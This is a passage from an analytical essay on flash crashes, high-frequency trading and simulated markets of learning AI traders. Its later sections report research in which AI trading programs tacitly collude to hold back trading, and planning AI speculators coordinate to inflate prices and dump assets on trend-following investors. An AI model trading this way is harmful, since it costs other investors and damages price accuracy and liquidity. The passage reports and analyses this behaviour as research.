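*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records that identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Intermediaries are accounts that traded regularly on the first three days but held very small positions relative to their trading volume. The paper classes the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

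Fundamental buyers and sellers were accounts whose net purchases or sales over the day made up at least 15 per cent of their trading, as one would expect of long-term investors. Small traders bought or sold fewer than 10 contracts. The remaining accounts, which probably included many arbitrageurs, were "opportunistic" traders.

| Group | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
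|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. But between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Even at these maximums, the two groups together could have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference. Opportunistic traders bought most of these extra contracts, perhaps because they could sell shares at the same time to offset the risk.

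Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's trading with price changes, second by second. Outside the crash, when the price rose by one tick (a quarter of an index point), the high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts in the same second and the market makers sold about 15. When the price fell, the high-frequency traders sold and the market makers bought. During the crash, the figure for high-frequency traders was almost the same, at 33, but the figure for market makers shrank to about 1, meaning they had almost stopped buying in response to falling prices.

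The main finding is therefore that the high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell. The estimate for the crash comes from only 13 minutes of trading, too little to rule out a change of 40 per cent in either direction. Even if their behaviour stayed the same, its effects may have changed, because programs that sell into a falling market do little damage while others are buying and much more once those buyers have gone. An earlier version of the paper, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published version draws no causal conclusion from its comparison of holdings with prices.

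The records also show that these traders were good at anticipating the next price change. On 6 May as a whole, they made 26 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting offer to buy at the best price, but they sold 39 per cent of the last 100 contracts before that price dropped. On the three days before, the corresponding shares were 34 and 55 per cent.

### Disputes over the cause

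The fund's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5 per cent of the E-minis traded that day, and not everyone accepts that its sale was to blame. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never accepted waiting offers to buy. If the program sold only to traders who came to it, it is a less likely cause of the collapse. But they also cite the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data and found that half of its orders were for immediate sale at the market price.

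Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* proposes a different mechanism, a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others, and if they stop, the seller has only the local buyers (Menkveld, 2017). An article one of them wrote for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

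This seems to contradict the regulators, who thought arbitrage had spread the fall from futures to shares. Both accounts could be right, because arbitrageurs may have carried the selling into shares at first and then stopped, leaving the E-mini without outside buyers. The regulators themselves suggested that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough in the last seconds before the pause.

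The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. The regulators credited the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned when they could identify the old prices. But frantic trading could equally have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause.

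In April 2015 the US authorities accused another trader of contributing to the crash. Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from his parents' home near London, had engaged in spoofing, or entering orders he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. The CFTC's complaint (2015) describes a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large orders to sell E-minis at neighbouring prices, so that the market seemed to contain many more sellers than it did. According to JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2016), the authorities alleged that his spoof orders made up well over 20 per cent of all visible sell orders on 6 May.

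In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. In a settlement described in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*, he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail and received leniency for helping to identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

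Sarao's admissions establish that he manipulated prices that day, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused it. They tested whether large orders far from the current price, like his, affect later prices, and found little or no relationship. They could not rule out that some programs looked for such orders and reacted to them, but they think that even if some did, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash.

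Spoofing works only if the spoofer can predict how other traders will react to false orders. If the authorities were right about Sarao's influence, he predicted the other programs' reactions well enough to profit from them, but did not know what those reactions might do to the market when combined.

### Did the fast traders fail to anticipate one another?

A common reading of the crash is that the programs were too fast and too numerous to predict one another. The loop between sales and volume, the trading of contracts in circles and the speed of the recovery all support this. A trader who bought an E-mini at the low and held it until 3:08 gained roughly $2,500, so those who could have bought and didn't had misjudged the next twenty minutes. The high-frequency traders could often predict which way the price would move next, but predicting whether buyers would come back was much harder.

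Many firms nevertheless protected themselves well with the information they had. The 1.7 per cent drop just before the pause would have cost the high-frequency traders under $4 million on 4,000 contracts, the most they ever held, and about $27 million on the 30,000 contracts that needed a buyer. The drop might never have happened if they had bought all 30,000, but no single firm could count on the others to share the risk.

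Suppose that ten firms must each decide whether to keep buying. If at least eight do, the price recovers and each buyer earns 1. If fewer do, the price keeps falling and each buyer loses 10. A firm that withdraws earns nothing. Buying is worthwhile only if the firm thinks there is more than a 10/11 chance (about 91 per cent) that at least seven of the others will buy too. Everyone buying is an equilibrium, but so is everyone withdrawing, because a firm that correctly predicts that the others will withdraw does best to withdraw too. Better prediction may even speed up the collapse, because once seven firms see that the other three have withdrawn, they know that the price cannot recover and withdraw as well.

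The crash was therefore partly a coordination failure that better forecasts of other traders might not have prevented. This gives some support to the moving-world hypothesis, since each firm faced a danger created by the other firms' caution.

We can learn much less from the crash about very capable agents, because the programs were so simple. The fund's program had no price limit, much like the two booksellers' programs, and the same company had already carried out a sale of this size more carefully. A somewhat more sophisticated program would have sold more slowly as the price fell. If the regulators' account is right, that change alone might have prevented the crash, as the steady-world hypothesis would suggest.

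Whether a more careful sale by Waddell & Reed would have prevented the crash depends on how fragile the market already was. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and listed the worrying news from Europe and the shortage of buyers alongside the fund's sale. Aldrich and colleagues think the sale and the unsettled market together are enough to explain the crash, but they also allow that the market may have been close to a critical point, where any of millions of actions could have set off a fall. If so, another order might have triggered the crash anyway.

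## Whether markets grew steadier as trading programs improved

The crash of 2010 shows how trading programs can fail together, but we need a longer record to tell whether they fail less often as they improve. If the steady-world hypothesis is right, sudden breakdowns should have become rarer as the programs got better, while under the moving-world hypothesis they should have stayed about as common, because each program's rivals were improving too.

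Much of the improvement was in speed. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable meant to save 5 milliseconds and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. A faster program doesn't necessarily understand the market better, so the record mainly tests the hypotheses for improvements in speed.

### Crashes too fast for people

Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps so quick that people could hardly have taken part. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 of these events, or roughly 12 to 15 per trading day across all the shares they covered. Very short events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

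The distribution of crash and spike sizes changed near the limit of human reaction time. The sizes of events lasting more than a second closely followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Price movements over minutes and days follow similar patterns. The power law no longer fit well once the sample included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

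Johnson and colleagues conclude that machines alone set prices on these timescales. They attribute the price jumps to crowding among fast, simple programs, as in the minority game when players have short memories.

The break in the statistics is good evidence that markets behave differently below one second, but much weaker evidence of crowding, since the data included prices and not traders' identities. One large order that uses up all the nearby offers can also move a price within milliseconds, whether a person or a program sent it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites earlier research on 2007 and 2008 that attributed 60 per cent of such events to single orders of this kind.

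### More events in 2021 than in 2014

Henrichs and colleagues applied a nearly identical definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The average share went from about one event every 48 trading days to one every 17. This increase appears to count against the steady-world hypothesis.

A third of the 2021 events, 492 in all, happened on 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. The market was in the middle of a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces traders who had bet on a fall to buy, which pushes the price up further. Without that day, the total for 2021 is 969, still 84 per cent more than in 2014. The three days before 28 January were also unusually busy.

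The 526 events of 2014 are more than 80 per cent below the yearly figure of at least 3,000 that Johnson and colleagues found in the earlier study, but nobody can tell how much of the difference is a real change without a count for the same shares in both periods. The 2014 figure covers only 100 heavily traded shares, in which an order of a given size usually moves the price less. Johnson and colleagues didn't limit their search to such shares. Their period also included the financial crisis, and the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions.

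Henrichs and colleagues also disagree about the mechanism. In 40 to 62 per cent of events, a single jump in the best available price exceeded 0.5 per cent, most of the 0.8 per cent needed to qualify as an event. The biggest jumps tended to follow little trading. The spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, was already widening before the event began. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when there are few offers in the order book. This suggests a momentary shortage of liquidity more than a chain of programs reacting to one another's trades.

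The evidence doesn't explain why the offers were missing, though. Henrichs and colleagues suspect that traders had cancelled them, but they lacked the full order book and the traders' identities. Cancelling is routine around the opening and the close. In the middle of the day, many programs may cancel together because they respond to the same warning sign, which would be the same kind of crowding as when the share-dealing systems paused in 2010.

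### Rarer breakdowns over twenty years

A longer series favours the steady-world hypothesis. Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, looked for extreme falls in US share prices that reversed during the same day. On an average day between 1993 and 2013, 1.03 per cent of shares had such a fall. Between 2010 and 2013, only 0.34 per cent did. If every year is given equal weight, the average for 1993 to 2009 was about 1.2 per cent, so the rate fell by roughly 70 per cent. Extreme rises were as frequent as extreme falls.

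The average depends heavily on the method. In a 2013 working paper with the same title, Gao and Mizrach gave 0.64 per cent for 1993 to 2011. Adding two calm years cannot raise that to the later version's 1.03, so they must have changed the definition or the data. But in both versions the most recent years were better than average, and breakdowns had become significantly rarer since Regulation NMS, a set of US rules from the mid-2000s that linked the exchanges more closely.

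Even as markets grew steadier, breakdowns were more likely when shares suddenly began to move together. The working paper also links breakdowns to surges in high-frequency trading. The published version instead reports a less direct link, that high-frequency trading helps to predict how closely shares move together. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if better programs made most days safer but sometimes all reacted alike.

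In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aliyev, Aquilina and colleagues studied shares, bonds and currencies in the United States, Europe and Japan. They found that spreads have become narrower and less variable on average since the 1990s. But in bond markets and most share markets, though not in currency markets, the rare, very wide spreads now stand out further from the rest.

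A distribution can become more lopsided without its worst moments getting worse. Suppose the usual spread falls from 10 cents to 2, while the widest spread of the year falls from 50 cents to 40. Trading is cheaper on both ordinary and bad days, but the widest spread is now 20 times the usual one instead of 5 times. A trader who planned for the usual spread may still be in more trouble than before.

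### What fast traders do in an extreme move

High-frequency traders could make markets steadier by buying when others rush to sell, or less steady by selling too. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that on average they made markets steadier by absorbing the imbalance slower traders created, and found little evidence that they caused extreme moves. But this held only when a single share was affected. When several shares moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders used more liquidity than they supplied.

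A firm can take on the risk of buying one falling share if the rest of its holdings are safe. If many shares are falling, the same purchases may take it past its overall risk limit, and its rivals are probably near their limits too. This support for prices is therefore least reliable in a general fall, when it is most needed.

The study uses a low threshold for "extreme" price moves, counting the largest 0.1 per cent of changes over ten seconds. A trading day of six and a half hours contains 2,340 ten-second periods, so a share would have about two extreme moves on an average day. A ten-second window can also hide what happens within it. If fast traders sell 100 shares during a half-second crash and buy 150 as the price begins to recover, they have bought 50 overall and appear to have steadied the market.

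Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, followed each run of price ticks from beginning to end instead of using fixed windows. They too found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off these events, but found that the traders made them worse by adding to the imbalance. They warn that the choice of method strongly affects the answer. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* likewise found that high-frequency traders used up liquidity during flash crashes, even when an exchange was paying them to provide it, and that slower traders bought at the reduced price.

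The most detailed account comes from the UK's financial regulator, whose staff could see which firm had sent each order. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018) examines 40 sudden moves in UK share prices between January 2014 and June 2015. Each move exceeded 1 per cent, affected at least two trading venues and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes, with no news to explain it. The paper divides the firms into 33 high-frequency traders, 29 "hybrids" (mostly large investment banks that use similar technology to trade for clients) and 190 others.

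High-frequency traders first traded against the price move, then joined it. In moves lasting less than a second, they cancelled their best offers and replaced them only after the pressure had eased. In longer moves, they kept making offers, but at worse prices. Hybrids did far more of the aggressive trading, which means accepting offers that others have already posted.

| | Usual share of trading | Share during the 40 events | Average realised profit per event |
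|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | about 30% | 21% | £2,200 |
| Hybrids | about 60% | 74% | −£633 |
| Others | under 10% | 5% | £1,177 |

Results varied widely around the averages, and the median profit of the high-frequency traders was only £98. Aquilina and colleagues couldn't separate the banks' own trading from orders they carried out for clients, such as stop-loss orders. Still, high-frequency traders seem to have protected themselves fairly well while making the price move larger, so they were competent when judged by individual payoff but not by how well they avoided bad joint outcomes.

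These studies agree that fast traders rarely start sudden price moves, but most find that fast traders worsen at least some of them. Some crashes that fast programs had deepened ended when slower traders started buying. This matters for the moving-world hypothesis because a market made up entirely of fast programs might have no such buyers.

### Later crashes and human error

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds (Treasuries) moved and reversed extremely quickly, on record trading volume. In a joint report summarised by the Federal Reserve (2015), US authorities pointed to a change in investors' appetite for risk, their existing positions, a thinner order book and changes in order flow. According to InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015), banks made few or no offers to buy for part of a six-minute window. As JD Supra points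 out, the authorities did not fully explain the episode, and they left open why trading had stayed so heavy.

Fast trading firms stayed in the market. FIA, a trade body that represents such firms and so has an interest in the matter, quotes the report's finding that they kept the spread narrow and reduced their risk by offering smaller quantities. The narrow spread can mislead other traders. If ten firms each cut their offers to buy from 100 bonds to 20, the best price stays the same, but a sale of 300 bonds, which the market could easily have absorbed before, now uses up all the offers. Each firm's precaution is sensible, but a program that monitors only the spread would not detect the change.

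Sterling fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered much of the loss. A committee of central banks that meets at the BIS pointed to a combination of light trading at that hour, automatic sales connected with options and stop-loss orders, and a pause in sterling futures trading in Chicago, which seems to have led some firms to withdraw from the currency market as well. The pause may have made the fall worse, because programs elsewhere relied on the futures price, whereas the five-second pause of 2010 may have helped prices recover.

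On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London set off a fall in European shares by mistakenly entering an order to sell $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the rest went to a program designed to spread sales over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. Two UK regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million for failures in its systems and controls. A better check on order size would have prevented this crash, whatever other firms' programs were doing.

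The fall in cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025 began after President Trump threatened to put an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Because news set it off, it wasn't a flash crash in the strict sense, but the exchanges' programs made it much worse. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and when prices fell far enough, the programs closed their positions automatically. These forced sales lowered prices further, which forced more sales. If each dollar of forced sales lowers prices enough to force another 80 cents of sales, the first dollar leads to five dollars of sales in total. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day.

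Only the 2022 crash began with an obvious blunder. It fits the steady-world hypothesis best, since more capable software should catch absurd orders. In the other cases, ordinary precautions and automatic sales enlarged a move that had begun for other reasons, and a firm could have improved its own program considerably without preventing any of them.

### Slower programs in a laboratory market

Researchers can change the speed of trading programs and nothing else in a laboratory market, but never in a real one. In *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues ran seven 20-minute markets, each with six postgraduate students and six copies of a trading program. The programs could act every tenth of a second in three markets and only every ten seconds in the other four. The experimenters gave each trader private limits on what to pay or accept, so they knew the price at which supply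 would meet demand and the profit available to each trader at that price. Efficiency is the average share of that profit that the traders earned.

| | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the programs | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Efficiency of the students | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Efficiency of the whole market | 96.0% | 93.6% |

Prices also stayed closer to the equilibrium price when the programs were slow. There were only seven markets, but every slow market was more efficient than every fast one. With groups of three and four, that would happen by chance once in 35 times, which gives the reported significance level of 2.9 per cent, the strongest result possible with groups of this size.

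The programs did about equally well at either speed, so nearly all the difference came from the students. Cartlidge and colleagues suspect that the students could take slow programs into account but ignored fast ones or found them confusing. They expect efficiency to rise again if programs carry out most of the trades. Because the experiment tested agents of very unequal speed, it provides little evidence about whether fast programs are a problem for one another.

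A larger experiment with a different program gave mixed results. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) compared programs that acted about once a second with programs that acted about once every five seconds. When people and programs were evenly spread among buyers and sellers, the markets with fast programs were 0.54 per cent more efficient. When all the programs were on one side of the market, the fast ones did worse than both slow programs and people. Greater speed can thus put a program at a disadvantage, depending on who else is in the market and whether they are buying or selling.

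### Why the trend does not settle the matter

The number of sudden events in the 100 shares studied by Henrichs and colleagues nearly tripled between 2014 and 2021. If those shares changed hands four times as often in 2021 as in 2014, the number of events per trade would have fallen by about 30 per cent. An investor who makes one trade cares about the risk per trade, while a regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe cares about the number of events per year. If AI agents become both safer and far more numerous, the same two figures could move in opposite directions.

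Rule changes could also have reduced the number of breakdowns, even if no program had improved. The fall in breakdowns reported by Gao and Mizrach followed Regulation NMS, and after the 2010 crash US regulators banned stub quotes and limited how far a single share's price could move within a few minutes. The number of similarly fast programs also did not rise steadily. High-frequency traders' share of US trading peaked during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, according to estimates collected by Henrichs and colleagues.

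The record is evidence against the strongest version of the moving-world hypothesis, in which peers become harder to deal with faster than any agent improves. If that version were true, two decades of faster trading would have made breakdowns much more common, unless the new rules offset the whole effect. In the longest series, breakdowns became rarer instead. The record is also evidence against the idea that better programs will eliminate breakdowns, because the sudden events of 2021 happened in some of the world's most heavily traded shares after years of investment in trading technology. The remaining danger seems to arise when many shares move together and many firms reach their limits at once.

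A cleaner test would change only the speed of trading, and only in one place. In 2016, US regulators allowed an exchange to delay all orders by 350 microseconds. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, pointed out that nobody knew how this would affect the market as a whole, and that the detailed data needed to study it were too expensive for most academic researchers. He also described a half-second episode in the shares of the oil company Suncor, in which delayed price reports arrived in bunches. Programs that relied on the slower reports may have treated each bunch as a sudden burst of trading and responded to it, so even a delay meant to calm a market could mislead many programs at once.

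## How AI traders perform when other AI traders are present

Traditional trading programs follow rules that people wrote. An AI trader can instead learn its own strategy from its profits and losses, and what it learns may depend on who else was trading. Researchers cannot measure the size of this effect in real markets, because they cannot rerun a year of trading without the other AI traders, so they have turned to simulated markets.

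### A simulated market with a known best strategy

The most direct test is *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025), which simulates trading in ten US shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola. Most of each company's shares belong to one "representative" investor, whose demand is estimated from the holdings that US investment firms reported between 1982 and 2021. Part of this demand depends on public facts, such as a company's profitability. The rest is hidden and represents mood and private beliefs. Both parts tend to return to their usual levels, so a share's price will probably rise when its hidden demand is unusually low.

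In each period an AI trader sees the price and the public facts, divides its money between one company's shares and cash that earns interest, and sells the shares in the next period. It can't borrow or bet on a fall in the price. Buying 1 per cent of the company's shares raises the price by about 2.7 per cent, and the rise vanishes when the trader sells, so a trader with a lot of money should buy less eagerly.

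The traders learn through deep deterministic policy gradient, which uses two neural networks. One estimates how much a choice would earn in given conditions, and the other learns to make the choice with the highest estimate. In each training period, each trader puts a random fraction of its money into the share, anywhere from none to all, so that the networks can learn from the results of many choices. After 48,500 periods, the random choices stop, and Gufler and colleagues measure the trader's returns on new data.

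The benchmark for these results is a trader that knows exactly how prices form. It can work out the hidden demand from the price, anticipates the effect of its own orders, and plays an equilibrium against equally informed rivals. No real trader has this knowledge. The benchmark represents the most that an AI trader could have learned.

### Returns against the benchmark

Gufler and colleagues ran the market with one, two and five AI traders, whose combined money equalled 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the share's market value. A shortfall of 1 per cent in the table means that an AI trader ended the period with 1 per cent less money than a benchmark trader in the same position. (The AI returns follow from the other two columns.)

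| Traders | Combined money | Benchmark return per period | AI return per period | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.89% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.04% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.51% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.75% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 2.17% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.90% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% | 2.97% |

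A lone AI trader falls short by 0.89 per cent with little money and by 2.17 per cent with a lot, so other AI traders don't cause all of the shortfall. The shortfall doesn't grow steadily with the number of traders. With 10 per cent of the money between them, five traders do worst, while two do much better than one, probably because each of the two has half as much money and so loses less from its mistakes.

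A fairer comparison adds peers while keeping each trader's own money the same. Going from one trader with 1 per cent to five with 1 per cent each nearly doubles the shortfall, from 0.89 to 1.75. But going from one trader with 5 per cent to two with 5 per cent each reduces it from 1.51 to 0.90. Results varied between the ten shares, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point, so the smaller differences may mean little.

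In the worst case, five AI traders with 10 per cent bought too much of the share and lost money, and each would have done better holding only cash. Compared with a lone trader who has 1 per cent, benchmark traders in this setting put 29 percentage points less of their money into the share, while the AI traders put in only 7 points less.

The benchmark return also falls, from 4.6 to 1.2 per cent, although benchmark traders make no mistakes. They compete for the same predictable gains, and their purchases use those gains up. Low profit among able rivals is therefore not a sign of incompetence, and a trader's shortfall from the benchmark is a better measure of competence than its profit.

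### Changing only the training partners

To test whether learning alongside other AI traders hurt an AI trader's performance, Gufler and colleagues trained one alongside benchmark traders instead. They then tested it against the same trained AI traders as before, so only its own training differed. With one training partner, training with benchmark traders raised its return by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. With four partners, the gain was 0.3 per cent when the traders together had 1 per cent of the market value, 1.5 per cent when they had 5, and 2.8 per cent when they had 10.

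Gufler and colleagues offer two reasons why AI traders learn poorly alongside other learners. First, each trader's random purchases move the price, which makes it harder for the others to tell what their own choices achieved. Second, a sign that a share will rise is worth a lot during training, because the other traders are buying at random and ignoring it. After training, they all act on it and bid up the price together, so the sign is worth less.

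### Three parts of the gap

Gufler and colleagues also split the gap between benchmark and AI returns into three parts by calculating two more returns. The first is the return of a trader who knows the AI opponents' strategies and best-responds to them. The second is the return of an AI trader trained against opponents that had already finished learning. All figures are in percentage points.

| Traders, combined money | Total gap | Opponents' mistakes | Failure to learn the best response | Noise during training |
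|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1% | 1.02 | −0.72 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
| 5, 1% | 1.07 | −0.63 | 1.87 | −0.18 |
| 2, 5% | 0.74 | −1.57 | 2.09 | 0.22 |
| 5, 5% | 1.77 | −1.39 | 2.53 | 0.62 |
| 2, 10% | 0.91 | −1.28 | 1.83 | 0.36 |
| 5, 10% | 3.02 | −0.88 | 2.91 | 0.99 |

The −0.88 in the last row means that a trader who understood its AI opponents would earn more than the benchmark return, because those opponents leave some predictable gains untouched. Their presence makes the market easier for such a trader, though this advantage would presumably shrink if they improved.

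The largest part, 2.91, is what the AI trader loses by failing to learn its best response to opponents that no longer change, so non-stationarity can't explain it. A more likely cause is that the AI traders react to things that don't matter. When Gufler and colleagues altered the public facts without changing the outlook for the price, a lone trader with 1 per cent still varied the fraction of its money it put into the share, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The highest possible standard deviation for a number between 0 and 1 is about 0.5. A better learning method should reduce this weakness, as the steady-world hypothesis predicts.

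Only the last part, 0.99, comes from everyone experimenting at once. It makes up a third of the total gap for five traders with 10 per cent, and almost none of it when the traders have little money.

The experiment with training partners suggests that peers do more than the modest harm implied by the split alone. The trader loses 3.90 points through poor learning, which is the sum of the second and third parts of the split. Training with benchmark traders recovers about 2.7 of these points, but training with finished AI traders recovers only 0.99. So the AI trader learned more from benchmark traders it would never meet again than from the opponents it was going to face. The finished AI traders' erratic reactions may make them poor training partners even after they stop experimenting.

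With benchmark partners, about 1.2 points of the loss remain, which is within the range that lone traders lose. By this calculation, the presence of other AI traders accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the learning loss in the setting with five traders and 10 per cent of the market value, nearly half in the setting with five traders and 5 per cent, and 10 to 17 per cent in the other four settings. These percentages are a rough proxy for *s*, the share of an agent's difficulties that comes from its peers. They give no value for *k*, because all the AI traders used the same learning method and Gufler and colleagues never made them more able as a group.

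The market as a whole usually gained from the AI traders, though less than it would have from benchmark traders. The AI traders made prices less predictable from public facts and reduced volatility, but they slightly worsened liquidity. When a temporary extra supply of shares pushes the price down, five benchmark traders with 10 per cent would absorb enough of the supply to reduce the fall by about 15 per cent. Five AI traders made the fall about 0.5 per cent larger, because they took the lower price as a sign of weak demand rather than a bargain.

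Training a program through entirely random trades is an extreme assumption, because a firm is unlikely to let it trade that way with real money for thousands of periods. Gufler and colleagues accept that their market may overstate how much learning happens during live trading, but argue that firms retrain their models regularly and that each retrained model changes the prices from which others learn. Their experiment cannot measure how strong this slower effect is.

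### Speculators that learn to hold back

Gufler and colleagues withheld information about earlier trades from their AI traders so that the traders could not learn to cooperate or retaliate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, allowed such learning, and their AI traders earned more than competition should permit.

Their speculators know what an asset is really worth in each period and trade on that knowledge. The more they buy, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less they earn on each unit. For example, suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual, and each unit that speculators A and B buy raises its price by 0.25. The model then gives these results:

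| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 16 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Both hold back | 12 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 72 |
| B holds back, A best-responds | 18 | 12 | 7.5 | 81 | 54 |

This is a Prisoners' Dilemma. In a cartel, both would buy 12, but the only equilibrium in a single round is for both to buy 16.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation. After acting, it updates one entry:

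new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the next situation).

Here *α* is 0.01, so each experience has little effect, and *ρ* is 0.95, so the program gives nearly as much weight to the next period as to this one. The programs experiment often at first and then less and less. They can't communicate, and they aren't told that they have rivals. Their only inputs are the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period.

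In a market with little random trading, two AI traders ended up about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, with profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. They traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After a large move, which suggested that somebody had bought aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then became cautious again. To test whether this response sustained the extra profits, Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, and the extra profits disappeared.

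Profits were also high when random trading was heavy, but for a different reason. An aggressive trade that coincides with bad luck produces a big loss, so the program gives it a very low score and seldom tries it again. A lucky aggressive trade gets too high a score, but the program then repeats it, which corrects the score. Over time the programs discard aggressive trades too readily, and since they all do so, they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

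These results do not fit well with the idea that peers always keep one another outmatched. With little random trading, each program's behaviour became regular enough for the other to learn from it. Like the cooperative player who faces a grim trigger, the programs have high regret but do well together. Other people are worse off. In the example, the price rises by 6 instead of 8 when both speculators hold back, so investors learn less from it about what the asset is worth. Dou and colleagues find that the market also becomes less liquid.

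Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. The objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but using a different word would not make the investors on the other side of these trades any better off.

A more serious doubt is whether programs in real markets would have time to learn this. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading. Dou and colleagues note that firms first train such programs in simulated markets. But it is unclear whether programs from different firms, each trained in its own simulator, would hold back when they traded against each other. Profits above the competitive level also shrink as the number of speculators grows.

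### Planning agents and trend followers

Basic Q-learning only reacts to what has happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a planning module that lets AI speculators anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The market also contains "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When there was enough of this trend following, the AI speculators learned to buy together after good news, push the price above the asset's true value, and sell to the trend followers on the way down.

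This takes more coordination than holding back does. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If the price never gets that high, the speculators can do little to punish one who failed to join in. According to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), the planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a more complex version of the price-based retaliation in the earlier study.

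Rising ability therefore affected the two groups differently. The planners could rely on one another, so their peers hindered them little. The trend followers kept the same methods in a market that had become more dangerous. If the trend followers could also learn, they might stop following trends that the planners had created, and the scheme would lose its source of profit. According to Dou's abstract, the planners converge on this behaviour when trend following is strong, which fits that expectation.

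Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory does not itself change how an algorithm behaves. The researchers' choices about how simulated prices respond to orders and who else takes part are a bigger source of error. An algorithm that behaves identically in a real market may still get different results there.

### Bubbles among language models

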